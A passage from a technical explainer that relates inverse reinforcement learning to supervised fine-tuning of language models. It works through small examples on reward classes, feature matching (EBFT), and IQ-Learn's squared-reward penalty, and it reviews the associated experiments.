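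The equivalence also bears on the complaint that teacher forcing, which trains a model on one token at a time, leaves it unable to plan. Blondel and colleagues answer that the optimal logits already contain the soft value of everything that could follow. They attribute failures of planning to the difficulty of reaching that optimum, which they acknowledge can be very hard. The network must use only the preceding text to produce logits that reflect both a token's immediate score and a sum over all its possible continuations.

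### Fine-tuning as inverse soft-Q learning

*Beyond Imitation* reaches the same conclusion from *IQ-Learn*. It starts from the max-min problem with a convex penalty on the reward. The penalty helps single out one reward among many. The paper states in its first proposition that supervised fine-tuning on text, with no discounting, is inverse soft-Q learning with a "linear conjugate", meaning no extra penalty on the reward remains.

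A formula from Wulfmeier and colleagues makes the role of the conjugate clearer. Their version of IRL measures the mismatch between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrator's with a chosen divergence, and adds an entropy bonus of weight λ. Each divergence has an associated function f*, its convex conjugate. After solving the inner problem, they average the following expression over the demonstrations:

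f*(−r) + r − λ log π

If the conjugate f* is linear, with f*(t) = t, then f*(−r) = −r and the reward cancels, leaving the negative log-likelihood times λ. Any other conjugate leaves a term that depends on the reward, and the one Wulfmeier and colleagues use leaves a squared penalty.

The divergence that corresponds to a linear conjugate is zero when the policy visits every prefix and token exactly as often as the demonstrator, and infinite otherwise. The IRL problem then becomes finding the highest-entropy policy among those that match every visit frequency. In the four-string example, a policy that matches the frequencies of "a" and "aa" must generate another "a" after the first with probability 0.5/0.6 = 5/6. The same reasoning fixes all the other probabilities, so only one policy satisfies the constraint. For the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, many policies could match the average road features,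 and maximizing entropy determined which one to use. With an unrestricted reward on text, the maximum-entropy principle gives the policy its exponential form but doesn't affect which policy is selected.

*Beyond Imitation* drops a term involving the policy's own visits from its proof because the term cancels at the solution, where the policy and the demonstrator behave alike. Taken literally, this argument establishes the equivalence only at the solution. But the inner maximum equals V(x) for every reward, so the two objectives are equal throughout training.

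### Two gradients for one objective

Although the objective is the same, a learner that adjusts rewards and one that adjusts logits follow different gradients. For the mean log-likelihood, the derivative with respect to the reward r(s, a) is

P_data(s, a) − P_model(s, a)

where P(s, a) is the probability that a response begins with prefix s followed by token a. This is the demonstrator's count minus the model's count. The derivative with respect to the logit Q(s, a) is

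P_data(s) × ( P_data(a | s) − π(a | s) )

This is the error in the model's next-token probability, weighted by how often the prefix occurs in the data.

Suppose training on the four strings starts with every reward and logit at zero, so the model gives each string probability 0.25. The gradients are then as follows.

| Letter | Gradient in the reward | Gradient in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| a, first | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.10 |
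| b, first | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10 |
| a, after a | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.6 × (5/6 − 1/2) = 0.20 |
| b, after a | 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 | 0.6 × (1/6 − 1/2) = −0.20 |
| a, after b | 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 | 0 |
| b, after b | 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 | 0 |

The last two rows best show the difference between adjusting rewards and adjusting logits. After "b", the model already chooses each letter half the time, as it should, so the logits there get no correction. But the model starts with "b" too often. Adjusting rewards corrects this partly by lowering both rewards after "b", which makes "b" a less likely first letter, while adjusting logits changes only the logits for the first letter.

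After one step of size 1, the mean log-likelihood rises from −1.386 to −1.299 for the reward learner and to −1.303 for the logit learner. The probability of starting with "a" is now 0.579 for the reward learner and 0.550 for the logit learner. Both learners are moving toward a probability of 0.6 and the same maximum mean log-likelihood of −1.221, but by different paths. This example is too small to show which path is generally faster.

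The computation required differs much more. A learner that adjusts rewards needs counts under the model, which depend on the text the model itself writes, so it has to sample responses from the model, called rollouts. For a reward r with parameters θ, the gradient is the average total of ∇r over the demonstrations minus the average total over the model's own responses. Gleave and Toyer derive this gradient by differentiating the soft values, and *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) derives it under random transitions by repeatedly unrolling the soft Bellman equation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual procedure, which at every iteration solves the soft Bellman equation and computes how often the policy visits each state.

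Rollouts are especially difficult when the learner has only a reward for text. Blondel and colleagues note that sampling from a globally normalised model typically requires Markov-chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that change a candidate step by step until it behaves like a sample from the model. In practice, these methods stop before they converge, so the samples are approximate.

With logits, the prefix comes from the data and the model only has to output next-token probabilities, so training can process every position of a response in parallel without generating any text.

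### Matching the states as well

Wulfmeier and colleagues give a reason to expect more from IRL than from likelihood training. They compare how often the demonstrator and the policy visit each pair of state and action, using the divergence that averages over the demonstrator's visits. It splits into two terms:

KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π) + E[KL(π_E ‖ π)]

Here ρ_E and ρ_π are the frequencies with which the demonstrator and the policy visit each state, and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The first term compares these visit frequencies, and the second compares choices in the states the demonstrator visits. Minimising the second term is maximum likelihood, but Wulfmeier and colleagues conclude that IRL also aims to match the visit frequencies. The divergence is in the direction usually associated with IRL, and *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) describes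 maximum-entropy IRL as minimising this "forward" divergence from the demonstrator.

On a tree of prefixes, however, the first term adds no new information. Only one path leads to each prefix, so the prefix's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the divergence between visits at a given depth is the sum of the next-token divergences at all earlier positions.

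For the four strings and the model that starts with equal probabilities, the next-token divergence is 0.020 for the first letter and 0.146 for the second. Suppose the visit frequencies average over the two steps. The data and the model share a starting state, so their visits differ only at the second step, and only because of the first letter. The state term is therefore half of 0.020, or 0.010. The choice term is half the sum of 0.020 and 0.146, or 0.083. Their sum is 0.093, which gives the first letter's divergence full weight and the second letter's half weight, whereas ordinary likelihood training gives both full weight.

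For longer responses of equal length T, the weight on token t is (T − t + 1)/T. Early tokens get more weight because they affect every later state. Wulfmeier and colleagues use visit frequencies discounted by a factor γ. If each finished response remains in its own final state, this makes the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which approach the equal weights of ordinary training as γ approaches 1. With an unrestricted policy, the weights do not affect the solution, because every per-token divergence can reach zero separately. They matter when a model cannot fit every position exactly and reducing the error at one position increases it at another.

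When paths merge, the state term can be zero even if two policies make different choices. Suppose two drivers each turn left or right with equal probability, and either road can lead to the bank or the station. One driver always goes to the bank after turning left and to the station after turning right, while the other does the reverse. Both visit every place equally often, so the state term is zero. This cannot happen in text, because the frequencies of all the prefixes determine every next-token probability along them.

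### What each assumption secures

Because the derivation for text relies on deterministic transitions, it is tempting to think that they cause the reduction to next-token likelihood. They do not. Causal-entropy IRL with an unrestricted reward reduces to the likelihood of the actions even when transitions are random. In that case, the inverse soft Bellman map becomes

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[V(s′)]

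and still returns a reward for every possible Q. The probability of a trajectory now includes transition probabilities, but these do not depend on the reward, so they make no difference to which reward is best. The search for a reward again becomes a search for the action probabilities that best fit the data, which is behaviour cloning.

Suppose people take the risky action in the previous section's gamble 26.9% of the time, and the analyst is free to choose the reward for each action. Rewards of 0 for the safe action and −1 for the risky one reproduce that rate. The same rewards would fit equally well if the coin behind the gamble were biased.

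Deterministic transitions ensure that the trajectory-level model, the causal model and the max-min objective agree. Under random transitions, the max-min objective may not have a maximum on a finite dataset. Suppose 1,000 bets on a fair coin produce 520 wins, and the analyst can assign a reward of +c to winning and −c to losing. The average demonstrated reward is 0.04c, but no policy has an expected reward above 0. The analyst can therefore raise the objective without limit by increasing c. The likelihood of the actions doesn't have this problem, because it depends on which bets the demonstrator chose and not on whether they won.

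The reduction depends more on the reward being unrestricted, which makes every set of logits admissible, than on the choice of states. The states determine which likelihood results. If each state contained only the last token, the same algebra would produce the likelihood of a model that sees only the last token. Blondel and colleagues note that real language models have a similar limit, because different texts can merge into the same state once they exceed the context window. They consider the tree, where different texts stay in separate states, the relevant structure for most modern models, whose windows are usually much longer than the text.

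With a discount factor γ, the same substitution gives a sum in which the log-probability of token t has weight γᵗ⁻¹. If the reward is unrestricted, discounting does not change the best policy, because the probabilities in each state can be fitted separately.

Full support means that every possible response has nonzero probability in the data. Finite rewards never give a response probability zero, so if a response such as ab never occurred, the likelihood would keep rising as its reward fell towards minus infinity, without reaching a maximum. Real datasets always leave out most possible responses. After a long prefix that occurs only once, the unrestricted optimum gives all the probability to the one token that followed. After a prefix that never occurs, the likelihood does not constrain the logits.

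| Assumption | What it secures |
|---|---|
| Deterministic transitions | Trajectory-level and causal IRL agree, the max-min objective equals the log-likelihood on any dataset, and logits give a reward without averaging over next states |
| States that record the whole text | The policy can represent any distribution over responses, and matching state visits adds only new weights on the per-token terms |
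| Unrestricted reward | Every set of logits corresponds to an allowed reward, so a search over logits covers the same ground |
| Observed actions | Each term of the objective is the log-probability of a known token |
| No reward penalty | The reward cancels from the objective, leaving only log-probabilities |
| No discount | Every token has equal weight, and exp(R(x, y) − V(x)) is the actual probability of a response |
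| Full support | Finite rewards reach the maximum, and the data determine the policy after every prefix |

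## When the reward is restricted to a limited class

Most IRL methods search only some of the possible rewards. The study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers used a weighted sum of road features, and a neural network of fixed size can represent only some functions of a text. IRL with such a reward class still maximises likelihood, because the max-min objective equals the log-likelihood for each reward. However, the model is globally normalised, and teacher forcing with the same features generally produces a different distribution.

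### One feature and four strings

In the earlier example, the strings aa, ab, ba and bb had frequencies 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the reward can now depend on only one feature, whether the string is aa. The reward is θ for aa and 0 for the other strings, so the analyst chooses only θ.

The globally normalised model gives the four strings weights of exp(θ), 1, 1 and 1, so aa has probability exp(θ)/(exp(θ) + 3). The likelihood is highest when this probability equals the observed frequency of 0.5, which requires exp(θ) = 3. Each of the other strings then has probability 1/6, so a string starts with "a" with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

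A locally normalised model can use the same feature in its logits. The logit for "a" after a first "a" is θ, since only that choice completes aa, and every other logit is zero. So the first letter is "a" with probability 1/2, whatever θ is. In the data, a first "a" is followed by another "a" five times in six, so teacher forcing gives exp(θ) = 5.

| | Data | Global model (IRL) | Local model (teacher forcing) |
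|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| ab | 0.1 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| ba | 0.2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| bb | 0.2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| First letter is "a" | 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Mean log-likelihood | −1.221 | −1.242 | −1.241 |

The models assign different probabilities to the first letter because only the global model accounts for later reward. Under its soft-optimal policy, the state after "a" has a soft value of log(3 + 1) = log 4, and the state after "b" has a soft value of log 2. The policy therefore starts with "a" twice as often as with "b", although the reward arrives only with the second letter. In the local model, θ affects only the choice of the second letter.

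The local model also fails to match the feature's average. Its probability of producing aa is half its probability of an "a" after "a", so the probability of aa is below 0.5 for every finite θ. IRL matches the average exactly, as feature matching requires.

Looking ahead doesn't guarantee a better fit. The local model's likelihood is slightly higher here because the global model has to give ab and ba the same probability, although ba is twice as common in the data. If the frequencies had been 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, the global model would have fitted them perfectly, with a mean log-likelihood of −1.242 against −1.299 for the local model. Neither model reaches the −1.221 that an unrestricted reward achieves on the original data, so a reward-based explanation of behaviour can fail when the reward class is restricted.

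### When the two classes match

IRL could not reach the local model's solution because its reward depends only on whether the string is aa, so ab and ba must receive the same reward. Applying the inverse soft Bellman map to the local model's logits gives ab a total reward that is log 3 ≈ 1.099 lower than that of ba. The two one-feature classes share only the uniform distribution, at θ = 0.

With one more feature, whether the string starts with "a", both models fit the data exactly, but with different weights. The local model gives a first "a" a logit of log 1.5 = 0.405, because most strings start with "a". The global model gives the same feature a reward of −log 2 = −0.693. It already has a separate reward for aa, so the new feature only has to account for ab being half as common as ba.

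Restricted IRL and restricted teacher forcing search the same set of distributions when every allowed reward maps to allowed logits and every set of allowed logits maps back to an allowed reward, up to potential shaping and a constant per prompt. Using the same features in both models does not ensure this. Even when it holds, a feature's logit can have the opposite sign from its reward.

### Easy to score, hard to generate

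The gap may persist as networks grow, even though a bigger network can represent more rewards and more logits. A reward can take little computation to evaluate while the matching next-token probabilities take an enormous amount. The computation needed for the backward sweep that turns rewards into logits grows exponentially with response length, and for some rewards there is probably no much faster method.

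Suppose the prompt is a logic puzzle with 100 yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions such as "x or y must be yes". The response gives the variables' values one token at a time. The reward is 0 if the response meets every condition and −100 if it doesn't. Computing it takes one pass through the list.

The first token's probability depends on every solution to the puzzle. Each solution has weight 1, while all the wrong answers together weigh at most 2¹⁰⁰ × e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. If there are any solutions, the soft-optimal policy's probability of answering "yes" for the first variable is therefore almost exactly the fraction of solutions with "yes" there. For example, with three variables and the conditions "x or y" and "x or z", five of the eight possible answers are solutions. Four of those have "yes" for x, so the probability is 0.8. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ possible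 answers.

A network that computed these probabilities even roughly could solve any such puzzle that has a solution, by choosing the more probable value at each step. When only one value leaves a solution, its true probability is near 1 and the other's is near 0, so an error of 0.4 would not change the choice. Finding a solution is the satisfiability problem, which no algorithm can solve in polynomial time unless P = NP. A transformer's computation per token grows only polynomially with the length of the text, so if P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no single transformer can produce approximately correct probabilities for puzzles of every size.

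The equivalence over all functions still holds, because a table with an entry for every prefix can store the answers. A globally normalised model doesn't avoid the difficulty either, since sampling from it also requires finding a solution. Its advantage is that it can check a proposed answer. A language model can also write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, which gives it more computation. Blondel and colleagues leave open how much these "thinking traces" add to what an autoregressive model can express.

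### How errors in the logits add up

Reinforcement learning after pretraining faces the same conversion problem. It usually maximises the expected reward minus the divergence from a reference model. Over all possible distributions, the best solution is

p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)) / Z(x)

This is a globally normalised model, so Blondel and colleagues describe this kind of training as distillation, in which an autoregressive model learns to reproduce a sequence-level model that takes too much computation to sample from directly.

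They bound the resulting error in terms of the logits. Let q* be the exact logits for a reward and q the logits of the trained network. If no logit differs from its exact value by more than ε at any prefix, the divergence between the two distributions over responses of up to T tokens is at most

2Tε

in either direction. The proof bounds the divergence of each next-token distribution by 2ε and adds up the T positions.

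For responses of up to 1,000 tokens and a maximum logit error ε of 0.01, the published bound is 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is too weak to be informative. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random variables, gives a bound of ε²/2 per token, or at most 0.05 nats in total. Small errors therefore matter much less than the published bound suggests. Keeping the error within ε on every prefix, including those the model would almost never write, is the harder condition to meet.

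Blondel and colleagues combine their bound with an existing theorem that, for a given reward, some causal transformer can make ε as small as desired. The transformer's embedding dimension has to grow with the vocabulary. A different transformer can be used for each reward, length and tolerance, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the puzzle argument.

The numerical checks included networks too small to memorise the data. One setup had a vocabulary of eight tokens and strings of length four, for 4,096 possible strings, and another had a vocabulary of four tokens and strings of length eight, for 65,536. The smaller transformer had 3,633 parameters and the larger had 76,609. The close match between the loss curves described in the previous section held for both sizes in both setups. The sequence-level and autoregressive models did best at the same learning rate, although the autoregressive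 model was slightly less sensitive to it.

The measured divergences also stayed within the bound. When one string had almost all the probability, the divergence fell to zero but the logits did not converge, because very different logits can then produce nearly the same probabilities. These results suggest that a restricted class need not cause a large gap. However, the target distributions were either Zipfian, with a few common strings and many rare ones, or random. Neither contained a problem that makes looking ahead difficult, as the logic puzzle does.

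### Matching the features of whole responses

Some fine-tuning methods try to benefit from the difference between sequence-level and token-level training. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, propose Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT), which returns to the older idea of matching average features. A frozen copy of the pretrained model reads the prompt and response, and its internal activations at 25%, 50% and 75% of its depth form a feature vector φ. Training minimises

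‖E_model[φ] − E_data[φ]‖²

for each prompt, averaged over prompts. The model writes several short continuations of a real text, and a policy-gradient method makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward for a continuation ŷ is

2φ(ŷ) · φ(y) − 2φ(ŷ) · E_model[φ]

where y is the true continuation. The first term favours continuations that resemble the true one, and the second penalises those that resemble the model's other continuations.

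Averaged over the data, this reward is linear, and its weights are twice the current gap between the data's features and the model's. In IRL with a linear reward, the same gap is the gradient used to update the weights. EBFT sets the reward directly from this gap, so it doesn't need to learn or store a reward function.

If the only feature in the four-string example were "the string is aa", the loss would be (P(aa) − 0.5)². A model with unrestricted logits could reduce it to zero without ever generating bb. The one-weight local model would keep increasing θ, pushing the probability of ab towards zero, even though ab makes up 10% of the data. Feature matching recovers the full distribution only if the features distinguish it from every alternative. Jelassi and colleagues hypothesise that their high-dimensional features come close to doing so.

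The name "energy-based" comes from a version of the objective that penalises moving away from a reference model. The solution to this version is the reference model multiplied by the exponential of a linear function of the features, with separate weights for each prompt. The experiments omit this penalty, so the connection to a globally normalised model is an interpretation of the method rather than an exact description of the trained model.

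They compared EBFT with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is teacher-forced training on the demonstrations, and with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). For RLVR, the reward was whether the code passed its tests or how much the translation overlapped with a reference translation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 coding problems with solutions, and Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 sentence pairs for translation. The table gives the best results they report for each method when training starts from the base model.

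| Measure | Base model | SFT | RLVR | EBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding accuracy, most likely answer | 0.484 | 0.483 | 0.535 | 0.548 |
| Coding accuracy, best of 16 samples | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.752 | 0.771 |
| Coding, held-out loss per token | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| Translation quality (COMET score) | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.725 |
| Translation, held-out loss per token | 1.870 | 1.782 | 2.454 | 1.670 |

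EBFT also outperformed SFT when both trained on 40,000 samples of raw Python code, where RLVR could not be used because there were no tests. Accuracy was 0.504 for SFT and 0.548 for EBFT, although their held-out losses were almost identical, at 0.501 and 0.499.

EBFT's lower held-out loss on the coding problems is surprising because SFT minimises this loss directly on its training data. EBFT's usual objective includes a small amount of the same token-level loss, but EBFT still reached about 0.25 without it, compared with 0.289 for SFT. Jelassi and colleagues point out that when the model is already close to the data, feature matching approximates a sequence-level likelihood if the features are rescaled to equalise their influence. This helps explain why EBFT lowers the loss, but not why it does better than optimising the loss directly.

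The equivalence concerns the best achievable loss, so the result doesn't contradict it. All the methods ran for two epochs on a limited dataset, and EBFT's updates are slower because it has to generate text. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, a summary of the work, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) accept that perfect teacher-forced training would recover the data distribution. Their argument for EBFT is that real models always have some error, which grows as they continue from their own output.

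The evidence that the particular features matter is less clear. Replacing the feature network's trained weights with random ones reduced performance only modestly, and using a larger 7B feature network made little difference. The gains held for models of 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters, and for responses longer than the eight tokens that EBFT generates in training. Jelassi and colleagues have not tested larger models or longer training rollouts.

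### A separate reward model for demonstrations

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) made an earlier attempt to improve on SFT by learning an explicit reward, in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. They chose the reward R whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations most likely. The policy is penalized, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model, so its probabilities are proportional to the reference model's probabilities times exp(R/β).

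They illustrate the benefit with three possible responses, a uniform reference model and a single demonstration of the third response. SFT gives that response probability 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and β, the best IRL policy gives it e/(e + 2) = 0.576 and each of the others 0.212. The difference comes entirely from the limit on the reward. Without it, the third response's reward would rise indefinitely and its probability would approach 1, as in SFT. SFT with the same limit on its logits would also give 0.576, because the example involves only one choice, with no later ones to plan for.

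In the experiment with a separate reward model, a 1B-parameter network learned to score demonstrations above the policy's own responses, and a 1.4B-parameter policy was then trained on those scores. The demonstrations were the 10,000 responses in a dialogue dataset that an existing 7B reward model rated highest. The resulting policy scored better than SFT on average, but the same 7B model that selected the demonstrations also produced these scores. The experiment therefore shows that the learned reward captured some of the 7B model's preferences, but it provides no independent evidence that the responses were better.

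Li and colleagues also tested a method that needs less computation and has no separate reward model. It uses the policy's log-probability relative to the reference as an implicit reward, raising it for demonstrations and lowering it for the model's own samples. On a 7B model already trained with SFT, the method raised the average score across six benchmarks from 59.48 to between 59.85 and 61.03, depending on which of six settings was used. Two rounds of SPIN, an existing self-play method that they treat as a special case of their own, reached 61.02.

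The contrast with the model's own samples may add nothing by itself. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a linear version of SPIN has exactly the same expected gradient as SFT. The gradient from the model's own samples is the average of ∇log π(y | x) over responses drawn from π. This average is zero because it equals the gradient of the sum of all the response probabilities, and that sum is always 1.

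A separate reward model differs because its exp(R) need not sum to 1. In the one-feature example, the gradient for θ is 0.5 − P(aa), and the term from the model's own samples, −P(aa), is never zero. The lower-compute method of Li and colleagues differs from SFT because it passes the difference in log-probability through a logistic function and reuses samples from earlier versions of the model. Any gain over SFT must come from changes like these, since the linear version with fresh samples would make the same updates as SFT on average.

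### Why a detour through a reward might help

Swamy and colleagues study this question mainly for preference data, where people choose the better of two responses. Developers often train a reward model on these choices and then use reinforcement learning to train a policy on its scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the choices. The two-stage approach usually works better, which is puzzling because neither the reward model nor samples from the policy can add information about people's preferences beyond what is in the data.

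The main equivalence theorem says that learning a reward and then optimising a policy for it gives the same result as fitting the policy directly, if the allowed rewards are exactly the log-probabilities that the allowed policies give to whole responses. Both approaches then maximise the same likelihood over the same functions. The best reward is the log-probability under some allowed policy, and that same policy is soft-optimal for the reward. The theorem assumes exact optimisation and, in its simplest form, an entropy bonus with no reference model.

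When the reward and policy classes don't correspond, learning a reward first and then training a policy on it can give a lower likelihood than training the policy directly. In the four-string example, IRL gives aa a reward of log 3. If we train the one-weight local policy on this reward with reinforcement learning, the optimum is exp(θ) = 3, which gives the strings probabilities of 3/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. The mean log-likelihood is then −1.253, worse than the −1.241 that the same policy reaches by teacher forcing.

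A policy with unrestricted logits would exactly reproduce the reward's distribution of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Whether this is better than teacher forcing depends on the true probabilities. Suppose the observed frequencies came from only ten strings and the true probabilities matched the reward's distribution. The simple reward would then be exact, while unrestricted teacher forcing would fit the sampling noise and have a divergence of 0.024 from the true distribution. But if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities, teacher forcing would be exact and the simple reward would have a divergence of 0.022.

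Swamy and colleagues propose that real tasks often resemble the case where a simple reward is correct, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one, as with the logic puzzle. In their example of a maze, a few successful routes can be enough to learn that the goal is to reach the exit without going through walls, while learning a policy directly requires examples of which way to turn at every point. On this view, the reward model learns a simple goal, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple goals.

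They prove that the two-stage approach is equivalent to maximum likelihood over this smaller set of policies if the policy class can represent the reward's optimum and the classes meet a further matching condition. But the only practical way they know to restrict the search to that set is to learn a simple reward first.

The main difficulty with this explanation is that reward models are usually as large as the policies they train, so the class of reward models is not obviously smaller than the class of policies. The explanation holds only if neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they could represent both. Swamy and colleagues cite several possible reasons why networks might do this, but don't commit to one.

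The experiments used summaries of online posts and the Pythia family of models. Both approaches started from the same SFT model, used the same preference data and trained with DPO. In the two-stage version, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest became a new training pair. GPT-4o, as judge, chose the two-stage model's summaries more often. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier.

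A sequence-level reward model, which scored whole summaries, predicted held-out preferences better than a token-level one, which summed a policy's token log-probabilities, although both started from the same network and used the same data. A sequence-level reward model much smaller than the policy was also almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the size of the policy. This fits the claim that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

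Swamy and colleagues are sceptical of the more common explanation, that training on a model's own output teaches it to recover from mistakes, because a language model usually can't delete a token it has written, whereas a driver who takes a wrong turn can get back on the route. Jelassi and colleagues and Li and colleagues both cite errors of this kind to motivate their methods.

Swamy and colleagues say that analogous arguments apply to demonstrations, but their experiments do not test this. Learning a reward is also harder from demonstrations than from preferences. Under the usual model of preferences, the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the normaliser V(x) cancels. With demonstrations, V(x) remains in the likelihood, so a method that trains a separate reward model needs rollouts before it can benefit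 from a simpler reward.

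## When the reward is penalised

An IRL method can also allow every possible reward but penalise large ones. *IQ-Learn* does this with a penalty on the squared reward, and Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2024. Every set of logits still corresponds to an allowed reward, but the penalty changes which reward is best, so the best model no longer reproduces the frequencies in the data.

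### From a divergence to a squared reward

The earlier formula from Wulfmeier and colleagues averages f*(−r) + r − λ log π over the demonstrations, where f* is the convex conjugate of the chosen divergence. They choose the χ² divergence, the average of (ρ_π/ρ_E − 1)² over the demonstrator's visits, where ρ_π and ρ_E are the visit frequencies of the policy and the demonstrator. Its conjugate is

f*(u) = max over t of ( ut − (t − 1)² ) = u + u²/4

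Setting u = −r makes the linear parts cancel:

f*(−r) + r = r²/4

The paper gives the conjugate as −t²/4 + t. This must be a misprint, because a convex conjugate is always convex and this function is not. It would also put −r²/4 into a loss that training minimises, so the loss could fall without limit as rewards grew. The appendix of *IQ-Learn* gives the conjugate as t²/4 + t.

The next step replaces the reward with quantities that the model computes. With an entropy bonus of weight λ, the inverse soft Bellman map becomes

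r = λ(v + log π − γv′)

where v and v′ are the soft values of the current and next states, each divided by λ. Substituting this into r²/4 − λ log π and dividing by λ gives −log π plus λ/4 times the squared bracket. The published loss absorbs the 4 into λ, which leaves

−log π + λ(v + log π − γv′)²

averaged over the demonstrated tokens. The first term is the usual next-token loss. The bracket is the implicit reward, since v + log π is the logit Q, so the second term penalises its square. When λ is zero, only likelihood training remains, as it would for every λ with the linear conjugate.

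*IQ-Learn* had already derived an offline loss with the same two terms. *RIZE*, a 2025 paper on imitation learning, also describes the method as applying an L2 regulariser to the implicit reward.

### One token worked by hand

Suppose every response is a single token, A in 80% of the data and B in 20%. The next state is the finished response, so v′ is zero. Shifting both logits equally changes only v, so training can choose v freely. The average of (v + log π)² is smallest when v equals minus the average of log π, and what remains is a variance:

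loss = −E[log π] + λ Var[log π]

Both the average and the variance are under the data. If p is the model's probability of A, the variance is 0.16 × (log(p/(1 − p)))², and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

p = 0.8 − 0.32λ log(p/(1 − p))

The solution is 0.8 at λ = 0, as in likelihood training, and about 0.68 at λ = 0.5. More data would not remove this difference, because the calculation already uses the exact frequencies.

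| λ | Probability of A | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.780 | 0.253 | −1.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.763 | 0.233 | −0.934 |
| 0.5 | 0.680 | 0.150 | −0.602 |
| 1 | 0.630 | 0.106 | −0.425 |

The original problem, which minimises the χ² divergence minus an entropy bonus, has the same solution. For λ = 0.5 in the published loss, the entropy weight is 2, and the bonus moves the policy from 0.8 towards 0.5.

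*IQ-Learn* gives the reward at the solution as 2(1 − ρ_π/ρ_E). Dividing by the entropy weight of 2 gives 1 − 0.680/0.8 = 0.150 for A and 1 − 0.320/0.2 = −0.60 for B, which matches the table. The reward therefore measures how far the entropy bonus has moved the policy away from the data. It is positive for tokens the policy produces less often than the data does and negative for tokens it produces more often. If the policy matched the data, the reward would be zero everywhere.

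This affects the theorem in *Beyond Imitation* that a reward can be at least as stable to learn as a policy. If the penalty has curvature of at least μ, the theorem bounds the reward error by 1/μ times the distance between the policy's visit frequencies and the demonstrator's. The proof assumes that the policy at the solution matches the demonstrator, but here that policy chooses A with probability 0.68. The proof still works if distance is measured from the solution's policy instead. It gives no bound for ordinary fine-tuning, which has no reward penalty and therefore no positive μ.

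### How the penalty divides a reward among tokens

In the earlier four-string example, many token rewards produced the same policy, because adding a constant to the logits at any prefix moved reward from one letter to another. When λ is very small, the policy fits the frequencies almost exactly, and the squared penalty selects the token reward with the smallest average square among those that produce that policy.

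| Letter | Reward paid at the end | log π as reward | Smallest squared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, first | 0 | −0.511 | 0.130 |
| b, first | 0 | −0.916 | −0.194 |
| a, after a | 1.609 | −0.182 | 0.398 |
| b, after a | 0 | −1.792 | −1.212 |
| a or b, after b | 0.693 | −0.693 | −0.194 |

All three rewards lead to the same policy. The penalty spreads the reward as evenly as it can, so ba and bb each get −0.194 per letter. This even split comes from squaring the rewards in the penalty, since the demonstrations contain no evidence about which letter deserves the credit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) similarly points out that the two terms in *IQ-Learn* other than the penalty stay the same under any bounded shift that depends only on the state, so they cannot identify a unique reward. The lecture note suggests an extra normalisation, such as an anchor action, and says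 the χ² term keeps the reward from growing without bound.

### One response per prompt

The penalty changed the one-token policy because the data contained two continuations of the same prompt. A typical fine-tuning dataset has only one response per prompt. The unrestricted optimum is then the same as for likelihood training, and overfits in the same way, because a model that gives the observed tokens almost all the probability can also keep their rewards close to zero.

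Any benefit on such data must therefore come from the limits of real networks or from the path training takes. A network shares its weights across prompts, so contexts it cannot tell apart act somewhat like one prefix with several continuations. The penalty then discourages the network from being much more confident about some of these continuations than others.

Wulfmeier and colleagues compare their method with a more direct way of smoothing, adding an entropy bonus to the likelihood at each token. The two methods differ even with one response per prompt, because the bonus favours giving some probability to tokens that never occur in that context. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one observed continuation and a bonus of weight 0.1, the objective is highest when the observed token has probability 0.81 and the other tokens share the remaining 0.19. A model sampling at those rates would reproduce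 a twenty-token demonstration in full less than 2% of the time. The χ² divergence prevents this because it is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a token that the demonstrator never uses in that context.

### Tests on T5 and PaLM 2

The 2024 experiments used models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, namely T5 in three sizes and a small PaLM 2 model called Gecko. The tasks were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), summarising news articles (XSUM), summarising online posts (TL;DR) and translating English into German (WMT22). The researchers updated all the weights and began with a short phase of pure likelihood training.

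They measured quality with each task's usual score, and diversity with Self-BLEU, which rises as a model's responses become more alike. On T5, the penalised loss improved quality slightly over likelihood training on both GSM8K and XSUM, and improved diversity more. Adding the entropy bonus to likelihood training gave a worse trade-off. On XSUM, a bonus of weight 0.1 made the large model's results so poor that they fell outside the plot, which is consistent with the calculation above.

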